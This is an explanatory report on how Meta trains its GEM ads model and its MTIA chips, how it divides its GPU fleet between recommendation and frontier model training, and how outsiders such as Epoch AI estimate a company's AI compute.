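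Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)*, report that Meta has replaced separate models for Facebook, Instagram and other products with a single central model. GEM is 2.5 times as complex as earlier versions, and at the largest size they saw it scale like a language model. They credit it with 18.9% more conversions and a 12% higher click-through rate. These are Meta's own measurements, and they don't specify exactly what they compared GEM with.

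Meta calls this "LLM scale" but has not published GEM's total training compute. A rough estimate is possible if "several thousand" of the latest GPUs means 4,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's B200, which peaks at about 2.3 quadrillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At 22% MFU, they would perform

4,000 × (2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) × 0.22 × 86,400 s ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day,

or about 30% of what the Llama 3 cluster did in a day. GEM would need more than seven months to match the whole Llama 3 run. It therefore trains on the scale of a large language model from 2023 or 2024, and it is small next to Prometheus, which has hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

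### Why GEM uses a quarter of its chips' speed or less

Meta divides GEM's end-to-end MFU into two factors:

end-to-end MFU = local MFU × scaling ratio.

Local MFU is what a single GPU achieves when it runs the model's layers without waiting for other chips. The scaling ratio is the share of that performance retained when thousands of GPUs work together. Meta hasn't published either number for GEM. If local MFU were 37%, the figure Hou and colleagues reported for Kunlun, and the scaling ratio were 0.6, end-to-end MFU would be 0.37 × 0.6 ≈ 22%, which is within GEM's range. If local MFU had earlier been 25% and the ratio 0.45, end-to-end MFU would have been about 11%, so moderate improvements in both factors can double it.

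User histories vary in length, which reduces both numbers. One person may have a few hundred events on record and another tens of thousands. GPUs work fastest on regular blocks of numbers, so the easy solution is to pad short histories with zeros. If a batch contains one history of 2,000 events and one of 10,000, padding creates 20,000 positions, of which 8,000 are empty, and the GPU wastes 40% of its computation. Meta puts the waste for GEM at up to 50%.

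Meta wrote its own version of FlashAttention, the standard software for fast attention, to handle histories of unequal length without padding. But some GPUs receive longer histories than others and finish later. The busiest GPU in each step had about 15% more work than average, which alone would limit the scaling ratio to 1/1.15, or about 0.87. Meta now sorts small groups of examples by length and pairs the longest with the shortest before sending them to the GPUs, which made training 4% faster.

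Attention over long histories also took a lot of compute. Meta found that GEM could divide a history into blocks of 64 events and compare events only within each block, without losing accuracy. For a history of 10,240 events, this reduces the number of comparisons from about 105 million to about 655,000.

Embedding tables cause a different problem because they require slow all-to-all exchanges between GPUs. For this reason, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gave each group of GPUs its own full set of tables. PyTorch's *Scaling Recommendation Systems Training to Thousands of GPUs with 2D Sparse Parallelism* gives the example of 1,024 GPUs in four groups of 256. The groups synchronize the tables rather than their gradients, because collecting all the gradients first would use too much memory.

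The copies also take up a lot of memory. Five terabytes of tables copied across 16 groups would fill 80 terabytes. For GEM, Meta also split each copy among GPUs that share a server. The GPUs reassemble the rows over the server's fast links just before using them. The extra traffic overlaps with other computation, so it adds little delay.

Communication can slow a GPU even when the network is fast enough. On Nvidia's chips, the communication software runs on the same processing units that do the training arithmetic, and Meta found that this reduced efficiency by up to 15%. Moving the data copying to dedicated hardware on the chip made full-scale training about 5% faster.

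### A chip built around the network

MTIA 300, which Meta (2026) described in August, is the company's first in-house chip designed mainly to train recommendation models. Its predecessors ran models that had already been trained. Meta had once hoped to use another chip for that job, but cancelled its rollout in 2022.

Bland, Antunes and colleagues (2026), in *HCCL*, explain that the chip favours memory and networking over arithmetic speed. It has 216 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 80 on the H100s that trained Llama 3. Five terabytes of embedding tables would fit on 24 of these chips or 63 H100s if the memory held nothing else. Using fewer chips also reduces the exchanges between them.

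In an ordinary GPU server, data travels from the GPU to a separate network card. MTIA 300 has 12 network interfaces inside the chip's package, each running at 800 gigabits a second, for a total of 1.2 terabytes a second. The initial systems use eight of them for traffic within a rack and two for traffic between racks. Meta can change that division by rewiring the network.

The chip also has 16 small processors, called message engines, that handle only communication. Before a job runs, the software plans every transfer and its order, and the message engines carry out the transfers while the main processors continue training. Heavy communication slows the main processors by less than 0.5%, while Meta saw slowdowns of more than 20% on GPUs.

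On a production model with 150 billion parameters, 40 MTIA 300 chips finished their communication 3.9 times as fast as an equivalent GPU cluster. Meta didn't publish the difference in total training time, which must be smaller. If the GPUs spent 30% of each step waiting for communication, a step on the new chips would take 0.7 + 0.3/3.9 ≈ 78% as long. The test was also tiny compared with GEM, Meta's largest ads model, so it doesn't show whether MTIA 300 could replace GPUs for that model.

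The later MTIA 400, 450 and 500 chips extend the line towards generative AI, particularly running trained models. Meta had already tried its earlier chips on Llama. Meta argues that language models that reason at length and act as agents will need chips to exchange many small messages quickly, and that a design built around the network suits them. Meta may therefore repurpose a chip design as well as clusters.

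### Language models inside the recommender

Meta now uses language models in recommendation, as well as models that resemble them. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li said that a language model now processes every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram and records features such as its topic and tone. Ranking models can use these features as additional inputs. For the bicycle video, the language model might label it a calm tutorial for beginners, which would help the system match it to viewers before anyone has watched it.

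In advertising, Meta introduced the Meta Generative Recommender, a language model that processes the ads and the user's preferences together and predicts the best match, instead of scoring every possible ad separately. Meta has deployed the first such model in ad retrieval, the early stage that finds candidates. Separate pilots that used language models to infer users' preferences increased in-app conversions on Instagram by 1%.

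Li also described two longer-term efforts. Meta is building foundation models, large models that many products can share, to recommend ordinary content and ads together, and it is developing what she called "LLM-native recommender systems". She said Meta reached its first research milestone in the first half of 2026 by continuously pre-training a large model on recommendation data, with "healthy scaling laws". She was speaking to investors and gave no size, compute or results for that model, so her account is mainly evidence of Meta's direction. It suggests that Meta expects recommendation training to keep growing alongside Muse.

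### How much carries over

Meta writes that infrastructure optimized for training language models "does not directly transfer" to GEM. As noted above, GEM's MFU was about 10 to 12% before the latest year of work, so poorly adapted software may waste half of the same GPUs' potential output. Standard attention software assumes long sequences of equal length, and Meta found that its attention code for GEM ran as much as four times slower on real user data than on synthetic tests. Language-model designs also don't always work best for recommendation. *From Language to Behavior* (2026) found that the benefits of longer histories and larger networks shrank sooner for LLM-style models than for a model designed for recommendation, though that model was the paper's own.

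Still, much carries over between recommendation and language models. Meta trains GEM on general-purpose GPUs, splits its dense parameters among them much as it did with Llama 3, and uses 8-bit arithmetic to speed up training. Ding and colleagues credited the language model DeepSeek-V2 with inspiring their design. Researchers also move between the fields. The Kunlun paper lists two of its authors as working at OpenAI, though they did the research at Meta. A platform could therefore switch a cluster from GEM to a language model without replacing the chips. The greater similarity also makes it harder to tell from measurements which workload a cluster is running.

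The trained models are far less interchangeable. GEM predicts the probability that a person will click or buy, and produces vectors for other models to use. It can't write a paragraph, fix a program or answer a general question, because its training data consists of ads and records of what people did. OneRec generates tokens, but they represent videos. Turning either into a chatbot would mean training a language model almost from scratch, although the chips and much of the software would still be useful.

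General-purpose models have the opposite weakness. Zhai and colleagues tested a version of their retrieval model that used only the content of posts. The right item was among its top 100 suggestions 11.6% of the time, compared with 35.6% for a version trained on people's interactions with items. A language model without a platform's behavioural data would therefore start at a large disadvantage, even if it understood the content well.

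An LLM-native recommender could combine the two. If Meta continues training a Muse model on people's behaviour, the result might keep much of that model's ability to write and reason, and it would be harder to argue that rules for general-purpose models don't apply to it. A new model trained on behaviour alone would probably be closer to GEM. Meta has not said which approach it used for the model that Li described.

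## How one fleet is divided between recommendation and frontier models

Recommendation models and language models now run on many of the same GPUs, so Meta has to decide how much of its fleet each gets. In February 2023, Susan Li said that basically all of Meta's AI capacity went to ads, feeds and Reels. But on the July 2026 results call, Zuckerberg said that a substantial amount of the company's compute went towards training models "to be a leading lab", and that a range of products used the rest.

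### What competes for the chips

The main uses need different things from the fleet, and a shortage hurts each of them differently.

| Use | What it needs | What a shortage costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking training | Hundreds to thousands of linked chips, near the stored user data | Models improve more slowly and fall behind people's interests |
| Ranking inference | Chips close to users, with room for busy hours | Worse feeds and ads almost at once |
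| Frontier training | Tens of thousands of matching chips on one network, for weeks or months | A later or weaker model |
| Research experiments | Many smaller jobs that can wait | Fewer ideas tested before the next large run |
| Assistants and agents | Chips that can answer users promptly | Limits on use, or a slower launch |
| Sale to other companies | Capacity that Meta can promise for a fixed period | Lost income |

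Meta decides much of the division in its annual budget. On the *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Li said the company began 2025 with a list of ads-ranking projects that needed staff and compute. She judged them successful because conversions were growing faster than the number of ads shown. She had a similar list for 2026.

In January 2026 the company also started Meta Compute, an initiative to plan how it obtains, manages and allocates computing capacity over the long term, according to News India Times' *Meta’s Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026). Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and one of the initiative's leaders, said in November that finding enough computing power took up nearly 80% of her time, according to Mint's *Meta eyes global expansion for its $145 billion AI push* (2026).

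### How much each side gets

Meta does not appear to have published how it divides its fleet between recommendation and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group that develops its frontier models. Its executives have talked about direction and priority without giving percentages.

In October 2025 Li said that capital spending would grow in 2026 for the lab, for "core AI" (mainly ranking and ads) and for non-AI needs, and that the lab's needs were growing the most. On the same call, Zuckerberg said the apps and the ads business were running in a "compute-starved state" because Meta was using a lot of its resources for future projects. This is Meta's clearest statement that frontier work takes compute that recommendation could have used, but Zuckerberg was also defending a large spending plan to investors, which gave him a reason to stress unmet demand.

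Li's remark allows a rough estimate. Meta expected to spend $70–72 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Meta (2026) later forecast $135–145 billion for 2026, an increase of $63–75 billion. If the lab's needs grew more in dollars than either of the other two categories, they accounted for over a third of the increase, or at least $21–25 billion. This could be wrong if Li meant percentage growth or if the plan changed during the year. The estimate also leaves out the capacity that Meta rents from cloud companies, and it covers only the increase in spending, not the lab's share of the chips Meta already had.

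Anyone who starts from Meta's total chip count therefore has to guess the lab's share, and the right answer changes whenever Meta moves work.

### Why a surplus might be safe

In October 2025, Zuckerberg explained why Meta was building so much computing capacity. Some people expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, within a few years, and others expected it to take five to seven years or longer. He wanted enough capacity for the earliest dates. If progress was slower, Meta would use the extra compute in its core business, which he said could profitably use much more than it had. He said outside companies also asked Meta almost every week for access to its models or for compute. In the worst case, Meta would slow its building for a while and take some losses on equipment it had bought too early.

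In Zuckerberg's account of the Reels shortage, Meta ordered spare GPUs for recommendation and later used them for language models. Here he planned the reverse, with recommendation as the second use for chips that Meta bought for frontier models.

A small model shows how much the second use matters. Let p be the probability that Meta turns out to need a chip for frontier training, F its value there, and B its value in the best alternative, such as ads or resale. The chip's expected value is

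p × F + (1 − p) × B.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chip costs $40,000 over its life, including power and its share of the building, and would be worth $100,000 in frontier training. If p is 30% and the chip has no other use, its expected value is $30,000, so Meta should not buy it. If the chip would be worth $30,000 in ads, its expected value rises to $30,000 + 0.7 × $30,000 = $51,000, and the purchase makes sense. Buying the chip for ads alone would still lose $10,000.

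For a chip that costs C, the purchase breaks even when p = (C − B)/(F − B).

| Value in the fallback use | Probability of frontier need at which the purchase breaks even |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| $10,000 | 33% |
| $20,000 | 25% |
| $30,000 | 14% |
| $40,000 or more | 0% |

Meta's executives in effect put the company in the bottom row. In July 2026 Li said Meta was short of supply, even in its core business, and had many profitable uses for more compute. (She first said "demand", which the official transcript corrects to "supply".) If she is right, Meta could justify buying the chips for ads alone, so the lab adds no risk of overbuilding. It would also mean that Meta values a chip in the lab at least as highly as one in ads, since it is leaving profitable ads projects undone to supply the lab.

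The model treats B as fixed, but B would fall as Meta moved more chips into the fallback use. B also depends partly on p. If frontier AI disappoints and Meta has spare chips, its competitors will probably have them too, and the resale price will drop just when Meta wants to sell. Offers Meta receives during a shortage are therefore weak evidence of what its chips would sell for in a glut. The value of using the chips for ads is less exposed to a glut because it comes from advertisers.

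### Selling compute to other companies

Meta had not sold compute to outsiders when Zuckerberg made this argument. Stanciuc's *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 1 July 2026 that the company was building a cloud business to sell its excess capacity. Meta's shares rose more than 10%, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026), which added that the plans could still change. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out GPUs, fell 10.8% and 12.4%. Investors feared that Meta, a major customer, would buy less from them and start to compete.

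About a week later, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) then described talks about leasing Meta's data-centre capacity to Anthropic. Under such a deal, a recommendation platform's clusters could train or run a competitor's frontier models, so knowing who owned a cluster would not be enough to tell whose model it was training.

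On the July call, Zuckerberg said Meta was getting many offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". He did not name the bidders or say how much capacity they wanted. He thought selling all of it for a short-term profit would be foolish, because he expected much higher margins from selling "intelligence", meaning access to models and agents that run on the chips. The following month, Tencent's president also put building models ahead of renting out compute that the company could already have sold at a profit.

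Meta was buying compute at the same time. Stan (2026), in *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*, reported in June that Meta had contracted for about 1.6 gigawatts at sites in Texas and Missouri. An analyst asked Zuckerberg why Meta would buy and sell compute at once, suggesting timing or different chips for different work as possible reasons. Zuckerberg answered only that the industry had far too little compute and that Meta had to balance current income against future assets.

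Timing is a plausible explanation. Li told analysts that near-term capacity was worth more than long-term capacity. A company that expects the shortage to ease could rent out working GPUs at today's high prices and contract for others that arrive later. It could also rent out older GPUs that no longer suit its largest training runs.

By September, Meta had put most of its effort into selling products that run on its compute. It launched Meta Enterprise Platform to offer businesses its models, agents and coding tools. Engadget's *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending* reported that Meta had not announced specific plans to lease out data-centre capacity. In November it chose Dave Brown, who had run compute and machine-learning services at Amazon's cloud business, as its next head of infrastructure. His experience is as useful for running Meta's own fleet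 as for building a cloud service.

### A new product at the front of the queue

Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that shares its name with the company's models, on 8 September 2026. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in about six weeks. Zuckerberg said on the October results call that compute is the biggest constraint on a worldwide launch, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*.

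Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* quoted him as saying that Meta was building the capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. He also wanted to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. A billion users would be about 100 times as many as Muse had in October. If each person used it as much as the early users do, Meta would still need about ten times the compute Muse used in October, even after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

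Muse makes it less likely that Meta will have idle chips soon, but it doesn't yet make those chips profitable. Bank of America's analysts expected it to take up capacity without bringing in near-term revenue through at least 2027. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, Zuckerberg acknowledged that Muse cost more to offer than many of Meta's earlier new products, and Li forecast that the AI businesses would start adding revenue in 2027. For now, Meta is using ad profits to pay for both the lab and the agent.

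### Whether ads could absorb the extra chips

Ads and feeds can use more compute, but each additional chip is likely to bring in less than the one before. As a rough guide to how quickly the gains shrink, the scaling law that Zhai and colleagues published in 2024 implies that every doubling of training compute improves Meta's main product metrics by about 1.8%.

Meta's ad revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $238 billion. On the rough assumption that revenue would rise in line with the product metrics, one doubling would add about $4.4 billion a year.

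Suppose Meta had $50 billion worth of chips to spare, and the chips would last five years, for a cost of $10 billion a year. The result depends on how many chips already work on recommendation:

- If the existing recommendation fleet had cost $10 billion, the extra chips would make it six times as large, which is about 2.6 doublings. They would bring in about $11 billion a year and just about pay for themselves.
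- If the existing fleet had cost $50 billion, the extra chips would double it and bring in $4.4 billion a year, less than half their cost.

Meta hasn't published the size of that fleet. Newer designs such as Kunlun get more from each unit of compute, but even if they doubled the return, the second case would bring in about $8.7 billion and still lose money. The calculation also extends a law from training experiments to an entire business, so it can only show why the size of the surplus matters.

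Meta's results look much better than 1.8%. In July 2026 Li credited GEM and a set of models that analyse people's activity across ads and ordinary posts with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. Better designs and richer data contributed to those gains, so we can't tell from them what extra chips alone would bring. Li also said spare capacity had been extremely valuable for scaling Reels. By October 2025 Reels' annualised revenue had passed $50 billion, which is good evidence that Meta could absorb a surplus as large as the one it had in 2022 or 2023, but weaker evidence about its current spending, which is several times larger.

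### What investors doubt

Meta's shares plunged after its October 2025 call because investors worried that its AI spending wouldn't pay off, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). The shares fell again in July 2026, by as much as 10% in after-hours trading. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*, pointed out that Microsoft, Amazon and Google could earn money from new data centres straight away by renting them to cloud customers, while Meta was only considering this.

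Meta's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $2.1 billion in the third. Quarterly capital spending rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion over the same period. Mint described this as Meta's first quarter of negative free cash flow since 2012.

Meta can afford deficits of that size for some time, since it held about $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. But it plans to spend heavily again in 2027, and Hargreaves Lansdown's *Meta (Q3 Results)* described a funding gap. Meta had borrowed more, partnered with the investment firm BlackRock on a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas, and announced a new class of non-voting shares that would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. The credit-rating agency S&P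 lowered its outlook on Meta's debt from stable to negative at the end of October, according to UA.News' *Meta appoints David Brown as head of infrastructure*.

The fallback argument doesn't resolve this objection, because a chip can earn more than it cost over five years and still lose cash in the first year. Better ad ranking pays back gradually, whereas renting out capacity would bring in money sooner. That may explain why investors liked the idea of renting more than Zuckerberg seemed to.

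Investor sentiment toward Meta had improved by October 2026, when its shares rose after that month's results, helped by strong revenue and the early popularity of Muse. In *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Gerut (2026) cited a note in which Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would turn into returns.

### What limits moving work between machines

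The fallback is useful only if Meta can move chips between frontier and recommendation work. A GPU bought for Muse can train a ranking model, though Meta's engineers had to do a lot of work to get GEM above 20% MFU. MTIA 300, Meta's own chip for training recommendation models, is much less likely to move to frontier training, but it could free GPUs for the lab by taking over their ranking jobs.

Meta now introduces five or six types of AI hardware a year, so a spare chip is often the wrong type for the job. Software tuned for one type may run slowly on another, and mixing types in one job wastes the faster chips. An Nvidia B200 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100. If both got the same amount of work at every step, the B200s would spend more than half their time waiting. Engineers can give faster chips more work, but that complicates the software and makes failures harder to handle.

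The location of the chips also matters. Ten thousand free GPUs scattered across several regions could run hundreds of ranking experiments, but they couldn't run one frontier job well because the links between regions are too slow. A ranking job moved to a language-model cluster needs its data nearby, and copying 30 petabytes over a dedicated one-terabit-per-second link takes almost three days. Ranking jobs also rely on the data readers that Meta moved out of some GPU halls.

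Work that serves users is harder to move. Light takes about 70 milliseconds to travel through fibre from Ohio to Frankfurt and back, not counting delays from switches and chips. Meta could accept that delay for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer, but it would use up a large part of the few hundred milliseconds available for ranking a feed.

Traffic to the apps also rises and falls over the day, so a platform needs enough chips for its busiest hour. In quiet hours it can lend some of them to research experiments that can stop at short notice. A frontier training run can't easily use chips that must go back to serving the apps every morning.

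Very large sites are the hardest to repurpose for recommendation work. If Prometheus has 200,000 GPUs, at the low end of Meta's "hundreds of thousands", it could hold 50 training jobs of 4,000 GPUs each, roughly the size of GEM's. Meta doesn't have 50 models like GEM. To fill the site, it would have to train far larger models, run many more experiments or use the site to serve nearby users.

Meta is merging its recommendation models, which could make this easier. By October 2025 the company had cut about 100 ads models by merging small specialised ones into larger ones, and it planned to merge another 200. Zuckerberg said that three giant transformers effectively ran recommendations for Facebook, Instagram and ads, and that Meta was working on combining them. One very large model would suit a gigawatt site much better than hundreds of small ones, but Meta would still need to serve it to users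 at a reasonable cost, which it can't yet do with GEM.

For 2028 and later, Li said, Meta is securing land and power now and will decide on chips and other expensive equipment when it knows more about demand. This greatly reduces the cost of building too early, because a GPU with a five-year useful life loses 40% of it by sitting idle for two years, while a building with a power connection loses very little. Meta can't delay chip purchases in the same way for 2026 and 2027, because it is trying to get as much capacity as it can in those years.

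## Estimating from outside how much compute goes to frontier training

Meta doesn't publish how many AI chips it owns or how many its frontier lab uses, so outsiders have to estimate both. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI chips, data centres and models. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 996,000 H100-equivalents for Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

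The range is wide because it is easier to count chips than to find out what they are doing. Discussions of a platform's computing power often confuse three quantities:

- Compute owned is every chip the company has bought, including chips that rank posts and chips still waiting for a building.
- Compute used for frontier training is the part that trains general-purpose models now.
- Switchable compute is what the company could move to frontier training within a few weeks, whatever those chips do today.

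Outsiders can estimate the first fairly well, the second much less well and the third hardly at all.

### Company statements and chip sales

In January 2024, Zuckerberg said Meta would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents counting its other GPUs. According to Epoch AI, Meta never confirmed that it had met this target. Epoch AI takes the plan to mean that Meta would buy about 340,000 H100-generation GPUs in 2024. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Meta bought only 224,000 Nvidia AI chips that year.

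Estimates based on chip sales start from the seller's accounts. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue and roughly what share comes from its largest customers. Analysts put Meta at about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that total, so Meta's share of data-centre revenue was about 11% (9.5 ÷ 0.88).

Epoch AI raised the share to about 13% for 2025. A share of 11% would have meant that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in a year when AI was driving that spending up.

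The estimate also allows for discounts. If the largest buyers pay a fraction d less than everyone else and account for a fraction h of the market, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d).

With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. This correction is much smaller than the disagreement over how many chips Meta bought.

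Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 1.84 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips and 458,000 of AMD chips at the end of 2025. Its combined estimate is 2.31 million, with a range of 1.87 to 2.84 million. The AMD figure is less reliable because it extrapolates from 2024 estimates of who bought AMD's chips.

Some of these chips weren't running yet. Nvidia records a sale when the hardware reaches its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and installation can take months more. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. The delay matters a lot because Meta's fleet was growing fast, having nearly tripled in a year from about 829,000. On that assumption, Meta had about 1.72 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025.

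The total also leaves out Meta's in-house MTIA chips, because Epoch AI does not track them. That was a small omission in 2025, but Meta's *Infrastructure Explained* (2026) says MTIA chips handle billions of inferences a day. Any ranking work they take over from GPUs frees compute for the lab, and estimates based on Nvidia's sales do not capture this.

The method works less well for ByteDance and Tencent. Epoch AI groups Chinese buyers together and estimates that they have officially bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia since 2022. It estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million more were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone, and doesn't know which companies ended up with them. It counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad under the cloud provider that owns them.

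### Capital spending

Meta reports its capital spending as a single total that covers land, buildings, ordinary servers and AI chips. The total was about $72 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is $135–145 billion. Meta's October 2026 results (Meta, 2026) don't divide this total between recommendation and frontier models.

Early in 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Epoch AI explains why this reveals little about how Meta divides its chips. Suppose 70% of the spending went to AI and the other 30% to the core business's ordinary needs. Meta's statement would be true whether the core business received 51% or 80% of all spending. At 51%, recommendation got 21% of all spending, or 30% of the AI part. At 80%, it got 50% of all spending, or 71% of the AI part.

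Other companies' filings come closer to dividing compute by purpose:

- Alphabet, Google's parent, has a line called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025 and consists mainly of shared AI research and development. It also includes staff, legal and philanthropic costs, and it leaves out AI work that Google charges to individual products.
- SpaceX, which now owns xAI, separates infrastructure and cloud computing for research from the same costs for serving customers. In 2025 the first rose by $1.44 billion and the second by $412 million. But SpaceX reports its AI lab and X together, so an outsider still can't separate Grok from the social network.

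Capital spending is more useful for checking the size of the whole fleet. Epoch AI estimates that a complete AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the electricity the computing equipment draws. About $26 billion of that pays for servers and networks, and the rest for the building, land and utilities.

### Satellites, permits and drones

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of its heat. Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling units and backup generators in satellite images, and use the number and size of the cooling units' fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From this they estimate the site's IT power, which they check against building permits, air-quality permits and company statements. They then divide that power by the power each chip needs to get an approximate number of chips.

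For Prometheus, Epoch AI estimates 676 megawatts of IT power at the end of November 2026 and assumes that the chips are Nvidia B300s. Each B300 accounts for about 1,944 watts of server power, and networking and other equipment add 14%, for a total of about 2,216 watts. The site would therefore hold

676,000,000 W ÷ 2,216 W ≈ 305,000 GPUs.

Each counts as about 2.5 H100s, so Prometheus has about 770,000 H100-equivalents. This fits Meta's description of "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs.

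On 31 August, infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roof vents of four tents in one group of six, and a nearby gas plant was running at about 69% of its capacity. Epoch AI concluded that the four tents were in use by then and put the whole site at 536,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate of 770,000 by November is partly a forecast because it relies on documents about when the remaining gas turbines would start.

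About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some early errors were much larger. For a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, the analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Announcements can also mislead readers who don't know which kind of power a company means. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* puts a site's total power at about 1.3 times its IT power, so a "one-gigawatt" site may have only about 770 megawatts for its computers.

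Coverage is a bigger problem than measurement. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's directory contained an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute, though the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. It mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so it probably misses many of the older buildings where Meta has run recommendation models for years. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis has its own satellite-based model but sells the results to companies instead of publishing them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

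Images also can't show who inside Meta uses the chips. Epoch AI has mapped smaller Meta sites in Aiken, with about 147,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Meta Aiken*), and Gallatin, with about 100,000 (Epoch AI's *Meta Gallatin*). It lists the user of both only as "Meta". The chips there could be training GEM, running Muse for users, or doing something else.

### Working back from Llama 3

Another approach starts from a finished model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 405-billion-parameter version trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The European Commission's formula then gives a total that matches Meta's stated budget:

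6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The next step is to compare this with what Meta's fleet could do. If all 350,000 of the planned H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform

350,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The Llama 3 run was about 3.5% of that.

Meta's count of GPU-hours provides a second check. The run took 30.84 million GPU-hours. 350,000 GPUs supply 756 million GPU-hours in 90 days, so the run used 4.1% of them. The two results differ because Meta's count includes interruptions, which bring average utilization down to about 35%.

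The answer also depends on how much of the fleet was available for training and how efficiently it could run. The table shows the Llama 3 run as a share of 90 days of available capacity. The lowest utilization is based on *Beam Model Technical Report*. The highest comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which measured 56% in training much smaller models on H100s.

| Utilization | Whole fleet available | Half needed for ranking and inference | Three-quarters needed for ranking and inference |
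|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.1% | 14% | 28% |
| 40% | 3.5% | 7.1% | 14% |
| 56% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 10% |

One well-documented run could have taken between 2.5% and 28% of a quarter's available capacity. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much of its fleet Meta needs for ranking and inference, which it doesn't disclose.

The calculation also treats the fleet as one machine, but Meta's two main H100 clusters were in separate buildings, with 24,576 GPUs each. One of them could do about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, so Llama 3 used half of its cluster's capacity over that period. The 350,000 figure was a target for the end of 2024, but the run had started by 1 February. If Meta had only those two clusters' H100s at the time, the run would have used 25% of their capacity. Llama 3 probably used between 4% and 25% of Meta's H100 capacity.

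Published totals are hard to compare because they may not count the same GPU time. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an openly documented Swiss language model, reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours for the main run. The GPUs have about the same peak speed as an H100, so utilization was about 32% by this count. But according to the paper, the 6 million hours leave out failures and early performance problems. Its more realistic figure of 4,096 GPUs for 90 days is 8.8 million GPU-hours, which lowers utilization to 21%. An outsider who multiplied chips by time and assumed 40% utilization would have estimated almost twice the true training compute.

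Most published totals also cover only pre-training. Beam, the open-weight model that the company Reflection released in November 2026, has 23.4 billion active parameters (those it uses for any one token) and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The Commission's formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take roughly 2 million GPU-hours at Beam's average utilization of 18%. Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 GPUs, or about 7 million GPU-hours, so an estimate based on parameters and tokens would miss most of the GPU time.

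### Why ownership rankings mislead

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that the five leading frontier labs, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the compute then in operation. The owners rent some of their chips to other companies and use some for search, advertising and recommendation.

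The table compares ownership with use at the end of 2025. The use figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Frontier lab | H100-equivalents its company owned | H100-equivalents the lab used | 90% range for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very few | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Very few | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
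| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | About 0.55 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

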